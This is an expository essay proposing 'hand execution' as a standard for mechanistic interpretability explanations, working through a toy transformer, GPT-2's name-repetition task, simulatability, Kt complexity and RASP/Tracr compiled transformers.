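# Hand-executable explanations as a standard for interpretability claims

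## What interpretability researchers claim, and how a transformer computes

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, so nobody writes down the method the network uses, and its developers usually do not know it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover this method from the network's internal workings. Its practitioners publish explanations of particular behaviours, and other researchers need a way to judge them. Under one proposed standard, hand execution, a person with only the explanation, pen and paper should be able to work out the network's output for a new input.

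GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives a convenient case. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information between words, under the label "Duplicate Token Heads". The gloss beside the label is that these heads detect when a word repeats an earlier one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the label, and they also wrote out a procedure that is enough for the task:

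1. Find all the names in the sentence so far.
2. Cross out every name that occurs more than once.
3. Write down the name that is left.

Someone who has never heard of neural networks can follow the procedure to get "Mary", and can use it again on a sentence about Alice and Tom. The label doesn't give an answer for any sentence, though engineers can use it to find where in the model to look. Because it leaves out what happens after the detection, it fits a model that goes on to repeat the doubled name and a model that avoids it equally well.

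But a person can follow the three steps whether or not GPT-2 small works that way. Wang and colleagues claim that it does, with one group of heads for each step. Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of what the model calculates.

### A transformer small enough for paper

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between.

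Take an invented transformer whose whole vocabulary is "Mary", "John" and "to", and give it the input "Mary John John to", a shrunken version of the sentence about the store. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token. Here there are three:

- Mary: (1, 0, 0)
- John: (0, 1, 0)
- to: (0, 0, 1)

The remaining steps mostly multiply vectors by weights, the fixed numbers set by training. The weights in this example are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. Each position in the text has its own running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer calculates something from the sum and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does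 no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. The prediction of the next token comes from the last position, so the example follows that position. Its running sum starts as (0, 0, 1).

An attention head brings in information from the other positions by taking a weighted average. It first scores every position up to and including the current one. In the example, the head's weights turn the vector for "to" into (1.1, 1.1, 0), and each position's score is the dot product of this vector with the one at that position (the sum of the products of matching entries). Each of the three names scores 1.1 and "to" itself scores 0. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10, and the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The average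 of the four vectors, weighted by these shares, is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

Before adding this to the running sum, the head multiplies it by a second set of weights. In this network, they reverse the sign of the first two entries and set the third to zero, which leaves (−0.3, −0.6, 0). In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $a_{i,j}$ is the share that position $j$ receives and $W_{OV}$ is the second set of weights. The first set of weights determines where the information comes from, and the second what the head does with it. Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two separately.

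The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the running sum by weights, passes each resulting value through a simple non-linear function, multiplies by further weights, and adds the result back to the running sum. The intermediate values are its neurons. The example has two neurons, and its non-linear function replaces negative values with zero. One neuron computes the Mary entry minus the John entry, which is 0.3, and adds twice that to the Mary entry. The other computes John minus Mary, which is −0.3, so the function replaces it with zero and the neuron adds nothing to the John entry.

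A final set of weights turns the running sum into logits, the output scores. Here the entries for the two names become their logits unchanged, and the entry for "to" changes sign, so the network doesn't repeat "to".

| Stage, at the last position | Mary | John | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After attention | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1 |
| After the MLP | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Logits | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1 |

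Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 60, 24 and 16 per cent. The network predicts "Mary".

The example leaves out some machinery, such as information about word order and a rescaling step called layer normalization. The bigger difference is size, since GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Even for a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues point out that a table of what one head does to every pair of tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody could hold the contents in mind. Stepping through a network's whole calculation, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term "simulatability" covers, is therefore far more work than stepping through an explanation of it, which is all that hand execution requires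 as a standard for explanations.

### Features, circuits, ablation and superposition

A network's activations are the values it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same from input to input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of that layer's neurons. In the invented network, the entry that tracks "Mary" is a feature. The term is used loosely, and *What is a circuit?* notes that early papers used it both for a property of the input and for the network's internal representation of that property.

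A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues treat features as the parts and the weights between them as the connections. Wang and colleagues treat whole attention heads as the parts, so a "circuit" in one paper can be much less detailed than a "circuit" in another.

Researchers test whether a part matters by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. If the attention head in the example outputs zeros, the logits for Mary and John both become 0, so the network no longer favors either name. Without the MLP, Mary's logit is still higher than John's, but by 0.3 instead of 0.9. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of a network may rely on the usual level of their input. They prefer mean ablation,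 which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of texts. Suppose as many of these texts repeat Mary as repeat John. The head's average output is then (−0.45, −0.45, 0), which still lowers both names by the usual amount and removes only the difference between them. The choice of reference set also matters. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over ordinary task sentences would preserve the information that some name is repeated.

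Superposition is the storage of more features than a vector has dimensions. The invented network doesn't need it, because its vectors have three entries for three tokens. With only two entries per vector, it could still place the tokens at equal angles around a circle: Mary at (1, 0), John at (−0.5, 0.87) and "to" at (−0.5, −0.87). Measuring how much "Mary" a vector contains now gives 1 for Mary and −0.5 for John, which should be 0. Replacing negative values with zero removes this interference. But when Mary and John are both present, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small networks of this sort, including one with five features in two dimensions, to study when storing extra features is worth the interference. It is worth it when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

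Researchers introduced superposition largely to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If Mary is at (0.7, 0.7) and John is at (0.7, −0.7), both entries respond to both names, yet the two features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this case of unaligned features and two others. Researchers now dispute whether superposition is the right account of real networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejects the reading of the early image-model examples that Cammarata had helped to publish in *Zoom In*, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies with doubts about language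 models. The dispute affects how long a written explanation has to be. If most single neurons have readable roles, an explanation can refer to them directly. Otherwise somebody has to untangle the features first, usually by training a second model, and the explanation then describes that second model's parts.

### What a claim can assert

Interpretability papers make claims of quite different strength, often in similar words. Some claim that a certain part of a network represents a certain piece of information. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that information from the network's activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot refusing a request. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, then refusal is decodable there, but the network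 may not use that information. An earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Causal claims go further by asserting that a set of parts produces a behaviour. The evidence comes from interventions such as ablation. Here too, Joshi and colleagues say researchers should claim no more than they have tested. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening at that place has that effect on prompts like those tested. This result does not show that they have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

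A claim about the algorithm is a claim that the network gets from input to output by certain steps in a certain order. The three-step procedure for Mary and John becomes such a claim once someone adds that GPT-2 small works this way. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that the learned weights implement algorithms, that different parts of the network handle different steps, and that the field aims to describe what each part does. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts, a valid explanation must trace a continuous causal chain, step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

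The hand-execution test applies mainly to claims about the algorithm. A person can't execute the claim that a head represents repetition. A causal claim predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on a network, but a person with a new sentence and no access to the network can't use that prediction. With an algorithm, that person can work out an answer for the new sentence, and can also change an intermediate step and continue from there to see the effect. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Hand execution tests for the ability to predict, while a causal claim may be enough for someone who only wants to switch a behaviour off.

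### Agreement in outputs and agreement in steps

The invented network and the three-step procedure both output "Mary" for "Mary John John to", and they agree on every other input in which one name occurs once, the other occurs twice and "to" comes last. However, the procedure crosses out names, while the network measures what share of the text each name takes up and lowers the score of the more common name further. If Mary occurs three times and John twice, the procedure crosses out both names and has nothing left to write, but the network outputs "John".

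When an explanation and a network agree in their outputs, they agree over some range of inputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) make this range explicit in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat an explanation as a program in a human-readable language, such as RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They require at least that the program and the network give the same output with high probability on inputs from a stated distribution.

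They then ask for agreement in the internal steps as well. The analyst cuts the network and the program into the same number of pieces and supplies a translation, written α, from the network's activations into the program's symbols. The first of their axioms compares the two after every piece:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

Here $t_{\le i}$ is the network up to piece $i$, $h_{\le i}$ is the program up to the same point, $D$ is the distribution of inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error rate. Another axiom checks each piece of the program separately, starting it from the network's own state so that earlier errors don't affect the result. The remaining two translate the program's results back into network states, insert them into the network, and check that the final output stays the same. Palumbo and colleagues want both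 the piecewise and the cumulative checks because small errors in each piece can add up.

Whether a procedure passes the internal comparison can depend on the translation. Suppose an analyst of the invented network translates "the name with the lower entry after attention" as "the name that step 2 crosses out". The entries −0.3 and −0.6 then read as "John crossed out", and the procedure passes on every input with one single and one doubled name, although the network compares shares. Telling the two accounts apart requires a wider range of inputs or a stricter translation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem across the field, including whether the criteria researchers use ever single out one explanation of a behaviour.

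A person who works through an explanation on paper and compares the result with the network's answer is checking only outputs. The intermediate steps on paper are the explanation's. To check whether they match the network's own steps, the person also needs to map them to the network's internal states and inspect those states, which can't be done with pen and paper alone.

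## The standard stated exactly: what counts as carrying out an explanation by hand

The theory of computation began with Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which defined computation by analysing what a person does when working on paper. "Computer" was a job title at the time, and many thousands of people did this work in business, government and research (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*, 1997).

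Turing's worker writes symbols from a finite set on squared paper and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The worker's next action depends only on the symbols in view and on one of finitely many "states of mind". Each action changes a single symbol or moves the worker's attention to a nearby square, and may also change the state of mind.

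Turing then shows how to do without states of mind. Suppose the worker stops after every step, goes away and forgets everything. The work can continue if the worker leaves a note, in a standard form, with instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine the rest of the calculation, so a stranger could take over at any point.

An effective procedure is one that such a worker could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

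1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. If the worker makes no errors, it produces the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A person can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The three-step procedure for Mary and John almost qualifies. Crossing out a repeated name takes no ingenuity, but "find all the names" requires the worker to know that "Mary" is a name and "store" isn't, and to decide whether to count "Will" and "Grace" as names. Adding a list of names would fix this.

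The words "in practice or in principle" make the third condition very weak. The encyclopedia's example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is always true by trying every combination of truth values for its variables. Each variable doubles the number of combinations, so a formula with 30 variables has over a billion. The test is still an effective procedure because Turing's limits restrict each step, not the number of steps or the amount of paper.

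### Following the weights on paper

Without limits on steps and paper, any neural network's weights pass the test as an explanation of that network. The weights are a finite list of numbers, the network's design fixes the order in which to multiply and add them, and a person can calculate the exponentials in softmax to as many digits as the computer uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full record of a network's calculation on one input its "straightforward explanation". This record passes the unlimited test and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They don't think it is usually a good explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating.

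GPT-2 small illustrates how much the limits matter. Thomas's online calculator, *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, gives the model's total as 124,439,808 parameters, including 28.3 million in the attention heads and 56.7 million in the feed-forward blocks. Scoring the vocabulary at the end uses another 38.6 million, because the model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token. According to TU Berlin's *The GPT Architecture*, each of these parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Processing one token therefore takes about 124 million multiply-adds. At ten seconds each, a person who never paused would need about 39 years.

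That is the work for one token. The sentence about Mary, John and the store has 14, counting the comma, and the attention heads at the last position use results from all the earlier ones, so the whole calculation takes more than a billion multiply-adds, or over 350 years. With the three-step procedure, the same person reads 14 tokens, writes down three names, compares three pairs of names, crosses out two names and copies one as the answer. These 23 steps, also at ten seconds each, take less than four minutes.

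### Simulatability

Lipton (2016) made the best-known attempt to add a limit, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. This definition applies to the model as a whole. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. A linear formula with a hundred thousand meaningful terms is decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody could work through it in a reasonable time.

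Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement to within several orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently interpretable. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-no questions that ends in an answer) can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

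Decision trees also show that "simulatable" can mean two things. The total number of questions in a tree can grow much faster than the number used to process any one input, so Lipton suggests defining simulatability separately for a model's size and for the work of running it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured only the work, by counting the operations a model performs on a given input. In their example, running an input through five questions takes 17 operations and running one through ten takes 32, whatever the size of the rest of the tree. They asked 1,000 people to run models without a computer and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

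Simulatability has since acquired a looser meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict a model's outputs, and the simulator can be a language model. This is a much weaker demand, because nobody has to step through the explanation and a simulator can predict well for reasons unrelated to it. For example, most English speakers would complete the sentence about the store with "Mary" whether or not they had read the label "Duplicate Token Heads".

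### Starting from a blank sheet

Some AI alignment researchers have objected that Lipton's definition excludes algorithms that people understand well. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method for choosing moves in games such as Go. The program plays out many continuations of the current position, records which first moves tend to lead to wins, and gives more playouts to the moves that are doing well. A person can learn this in an hour, but running a strong version by hand would take too long to pass Lipton's test.

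The proposed remedy splits simulatability into two kinds. An algorithm has decision simulatability if a person can step through it and reach the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, give up all sources of information about it, and then carry it out with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search has theory simulatability, but a large network does not, because nobody can memorise its weights.

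A stronger claim in the original argument was that people can simulate a model only if it is at or below human level, since otherwise they could beat it at its own task by copying its steps. A critic replied that training might discover a very simple rule nobody had thought of, which people could then follow to do better than any human had before.

A more damaging objection was that large decision trees also fail the blank-sheet test, because nobody could remember all the questions. The proposal's author accepted this and said that only small trees are interpretable. Another critic pointed out that networks pass if the person keeps the training data. The person could memorise the training algorithm, including how it generates the pseudo-random starting weights, and train an identical network on paper. The author replied that this makes the training procedure transparent but not the model.

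*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) defends a similar distinction. A few pages of code can specify how a network learns, and students who study that code understand it. Yet nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, even with every weight available.

If a person with enough paper can run any program, the blank-sheet test may really be about compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a description short enough to remember. Lillicrap and Kording consider compactness necessary for what people would call a meaningful understanding, at least so far. They contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose, with Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve play. A short description of good Go play may not exist.

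### Kt complexity

The standard measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It ignores running time. As *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out, a very short program that runs for a million years isn't very practical. Participants in the discussion of theory simulatability therefore suggested Kt complexity, which charges for both. Its definition appears in Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984:

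$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log t \,\}$$

The minimum is over all programs $p$ that output $x$ when given $y$, where $|p|$ is the program's length and $t$ is its running time. For a network, $y$ could be a list of inputs and $x$ the list of the network's outputs.

The logarithm makes sense when searching for an unknown program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates to try, which adds as much work as doubling the running time of every candidate. Levin shows that trying solutions in order of increasing Kt is, within a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any search problem.

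Counting running time by its logarithm gives it far too little weight for a person who already has the program and wants to run it. In base 2, making a program a million times slower adds about 20 bits, as much as lengthening it by two or three letters. GPT-2 small's weights, at 16 bits each, take up about two billion bits, and the 39 years of multiplication for one token add only 27 more.

Kt is also a minimum over all possible programs, so it describes the behaviour and not any particular explanation of it. A network's behaviour could have a low Kt even if nobody had found the short program. Judging a written explanation would require scoring its text and its running time separately. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a variant, written K<sup>t</sup>, which is the length of the shortest program that runs within a time limit fixed in advance. This is closer to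 what hand execution needs, because a person has separate limits on time and paper.

### A bounded definition

Let $E$ be an explanation of a network $M$, and let $E(x)$ be the answer that a person reaches by following $E$ correctly on the input $x$. The explanation is hand-executable, for a range of inputs $D$ and a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, if

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[E(x) = M(x)\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

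and the person stays within fixed limits on steps, storage, preparation and prior knowledge. If the person runs out of steps or finds no instruction that applies, the input counts as a disagreement. The last column of the table gives illustrative settings for the Mary-and-John procedure.

| Parameter | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Where the explanation applies | Sentences with one single and one doubled name, ending in "to" |
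| Agreement | Which output has to match, and how often | The higher-scoring of the two names, in 95 per cent of sentences |
| Steps | The most actions allowed per input | 50 |
| Storage on paper | Room for the explanation and for working notes | One page |
| Storage in the head | What the person holds between notes | The current instruction and one name |
| Preparation | Study time, and whether the text stays at hand | Five minutes, with the text |
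| Assumed knowledge | What the person can do without instructions | Read English and recognise names |

Earlier versions of the standard set these parameters differently. Under theory simulatability, a person has a few hours to prepare, then works without the text and with no limit on the number of steps. In Lipton's version, the model is its own explanation, so the two agree automatically, and whether the model meets the standard depends only on the time limit. Donald Michie's "human window" covers programs that need no more storage and computation than a person can manage.

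The parameters also interact. Turing's notes show that a worker can write down almost anything instead of keeping it in their head, but this takes more steps. A limit on what the worker can keep in their head therefore restricts little unless the number of steps is also tightly limited.

Assumed knowledge is the easiest parameter to abuse. Any English speaker can follow the explanation "write the word that a fluent speaker would expect next" in one step, and the result would often agree with GPT-2 small. But the reader gets the answer entirely from their own knowledge of English. The assumed knowledge must therefore exclude the ability the explanation is meant to explain. Recognising names is a borderline case, because a researcher might well want to know how the network does that too.

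The definition covers only agreement in outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They call agreement in steps explanatory faithfulness, and establishing it still requires a check inside the network, such as the one Palumbo and colleagues propose.

Three awkward cases show which limits do the work.

A lookup table could list the network's answer to every sentence of the form "When A and B went to the store, B gave a drink to", where either name can be the one repeated. With 100 names to choose from, there are 19,800 such sentences. The table would match the network perfectly, and if its rows were in alphabetical order, a person could find the right one in about 15 comparisons. But at 50 rows to a page, it would fill 396 pages. With 1,000 names it would fill about 40,000, while the three-step procedure would stay the same length. The paper limit rules out the table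 only when the range of inputs is wide. For a range of ten sentences, the table passes, and it may be as good an explanation as such a small range permits.

Tables like this give the upper bound on Kt. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that a string's Kt is never much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the string and print it.

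A full decision tree with 20 questions on every path contains over a million questions in total. By the method of Slack and colleagues, running it takes about 62 operations, few enough to do easily by hand. But writing it down takes about 21,000 pages, so it fails on paper storage. Without the text, it would also fail on preparation.

A short program can take too long to carry out by hand. "Play out every possible continuation and choose a move after which the opponent cannot force a win" is a complete strategy for never losing at tic-tac-toe, and it is short enough for anyone to remember. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible games at 255,168, so at ten seconds a game the first move takes about a month. Only the step limit excludes this strategy. Kt barely penalizes the running time, since 255,168 games add only about 18 bits. Following the three rules for tic-tac-toe gives equally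 safe moves within a minute or so.

### Why ask anyone to execute an explanation

The case for the standard has three premises:

1. An explanation of a network's algorithm has to fix every step.
2. A vague explanation leaves some steps open, and readers who already know the answer fill them in, often without noticing.
3. A person who has only the text, a new input and the agreed background knowledge cannot fill them in, and has to stop or guess.

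If these are right, executing an explanation exposes gaps that reading it would miss.

The first premise should require an explanation to specify each step only in as much detail as a person with the assumed knowledge needs to carry it out. For example, "Sort the names alphabetically" does not say which sorting method to use, but a person who knows how to sort can follow it and will always get the same result. The instruction is too vague, however, if the claim is that the network uses a particular sorting method.

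Some evidence supports the second premise. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behaviour. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of an explanation that looks informative but leaves out the important step. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Either map shows which parts of the image matter, but not how to get from them to a label.

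The third premise is the weakest, because people cannot easily set aside what they know. A volunteer given a vague account of the Mary-and-John task will answer "Mary" anyway, and no one will notice what the account left out. The test is more informative on inputs where common sense gives no answer or the wrong one, for instance sentences that the network completes badly. The invented network's input with three Marys and two Johns is such a case, because the procedure leaves the person with a blank page. Someone who only read the three steps would probably not have thought to ask what happens when the page is blank.

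Even if all three premises hold, they support only the requirement that an explanation be executable, not that a person be able to execute it. A computer is less likely than any volunteer to fill gaps in an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are "runnable", meaning pseudocode (a program outline in near-ordinary language) that someone could turn into a working program. The limits on steps and paper need a different defence, which is that people should be able to use the explanation. A million-line program can have no gaps and still be as hard for readers to understand as the model's weights.

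### Lipton, Filan and Rudin

Lipton identifies simulatability as one of several meanings of "interpretable", but does not demand that models be simulatable. Lipton's objection is that researchers claim interpretability without saying which meaning they intend.

In 2018, Daniel Filan proposed mechanistic transparency, which sets a requirement for explanations rather than models. CHAI announced the proposal in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). Tools would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode that developers could read without running the system. The pseudocode could use high-level operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided that each had its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Substituting all the pieces back in should give the original network, or one so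 close that the differences don't matter.

The hour applies to each piece, and an account of a large network might consist of many thousands of pieces. Nobody could execute the whole by hand, so such an account could satisfy Filan's proposal but not the bounded definition. Filan's later essay, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, adds that developers should reach their verdict before deploying a system, and that the transparency method should rest on a trusted algorithm rather than another machine-learning system.

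Cynthia Rudin wants to do without separate explanations, at least for high-stakes decisions. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information, so if people mistype one item in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain an error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate, and a judge or defendant could work through it by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the policy Rudin draws from such cases, which is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

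Rudin also argues against the kind of explanation that Filan hopes for. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

The argument is strong when an explanation has to cover everything a model does. It is weaker for language models, where researchers usually explain one narrow behaviour. A perfect procedure for the Mary and John example would not replace GPT-2 small, which does many other things. When an explanation does cover a whole network, Filan comes close to agreeing with Rudin. If the reconstructed network differs slightly from the original, Filan suggests deploying the reconstruction, because the explanation describes it exactly.

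## RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them

If a search for a short explanation of a trained network fails, the method may be bad, or there may be no short explanation. A compiled transformer is known to have one, because a researcher first writes a program that a person can follow, and a compiler then calculates weights that make a transformer run it.

### The language

Most of these programs are in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token of the input. The language provides `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. The programmer builds new sequences from these two with three main operations.

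| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | Works out a new value at each position from the values already there | Feed-forward block (MLP) |
| `select` | Fills in a square table, marking each pair of positions that meets a condition | An attention head's shares |
| `aggregate` | Averages a sequence over the marked positions in each row of the table | The average the head takes with those shares |

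Only `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions, as only attention does in a transformer. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could therefore work out how large a transformer a program needs. Each `aggregate` uses one attention head, in a later layer than everything it depends on.

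A further operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions in each row. With it, the Mary-and-John procedure becomes a RASP program:

1. For each token, count the tokens equal to it. For "Mary John John to" the counts are 1, 2, 2, 1.
2. Mark every name with a count of 1. Only "Mary" qualifies.
3. Select the marked position and aggregate the tokens there, which gives "Mary".

Writing the procedure in RASP closes one of its gaps. The original version left the worker with a blank page when the input had three Marys and two Johns. In RASP, `aggregate` returns a default value when nothing is marked, and the programmer can choose that value.

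It also exposes a problem with the order of the steps, even though either order gives the same answer on paper. RASP normally lets every position use the whole input, but a position in GPT-2 small can use only itself and earlier positions. At the first "John" the count would be 1, because the second "John" comes later, so the program would fail to cross out the first. A program for GPT-2 small has to detect the repetition at the second "John" and send that information to the last position, which then excludes the name.

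### One program by hand

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a three-line program as their main example. It calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x a c x, the first line compares each token with "x" and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the values of `is_x` over the marked positions. Each row in the table below shows the marks for one position, with a 1 for each marked position.

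| Position | x | a | c | x | Sum of `is_x` | Marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 (x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

Someone who follows the program exactly makes 4 comparisons for the first line and 16 for the table, then adds up 10 marked values and does 4 divisions. These 34 steps take under six minutes at ten seconds each. An input of $n$ tokens takes $1.5n^2 + 2.5n$ steps, so a limit of 50 steps, as in the illustrative settings for the Mary-and-John procedure, allows up to five tokens. An input of 100 tokens takes 15,250 steps.

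Most people would soon stop filling in the table and instead keep a running count of the x's, dividing it by the number of tokens read. This takes about three steps per token and always gives the same answer as the table. But the transformer keeps no running count. It calculates all the rows at once, each separately from the others. A person who takes the shortcut is therefore executing a different explanation, which matches the network's outputs but not its steps.

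### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues showed which part of a transformer each RASP operation needs but did not calculate the weights. Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that calculates them.

The compiler first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation, and lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. Each variable then gets its own entries in the residual stream. A numerical variable such as `frac_prevs` holds its value in one entry. A categorical variable gets one entry for each possible value, with a 1 in the entry for the current value and 0 in the rest. The compiled example uses 14 entries per position: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`.

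A selector becomes the weights that produce an attention head's scores, with 1 for a marked pair and 0 for an unmarked one. Softmax would normally turn such scores into a mild preference, like the shares of 0.3 and 0.1 in the invented network. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 first, so that an unmarked position receives less than $10^{-43}$ of what a marked one does. If row $i$ has $n_i$ marks, the shares are in effect

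$$a_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1/n_i & \text{if position } j \text{ is marked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shares in a row always add up to one, even when the row has no marks. Tracr therefore adds a special token at the beginning of every input to receive the share in that case. The token's score is one half, which matters only when nothing else scores 1. The same token makes it possible to count marks. If it always scores as much as a marked position, its share in a row with $w$ marks is $1/(1+w)$. The next MLP turns this share, $s$, into the count by calculating $1/s - 1$.

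Tracr turns elementwise operations into MLPs. For categorical variables, the MLP is a lookup table. It approximates operations on numerical variables by dividing the input range into small intervals and storing an output for each. Finally, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The resulting network is correct but sometimes larger than necessary. The example has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because Tracr's networks alternate the two kinds of layer and always start with attention.

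Some instructions that are simple on paper have no direct equivalent in the weights. For example, a programmer may want to select the positions that meet either of two conditions. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After the multiplication by 100, nearly all the attention goes to the positions with 2, so the head computes "and" instead of "or". Lindner and colleagues prove that when the variables have separate entries, no choice of scores gives "or" except in special cases. Tracr therefore forbids combined selectors, so the programmer has to create a combined variable first.

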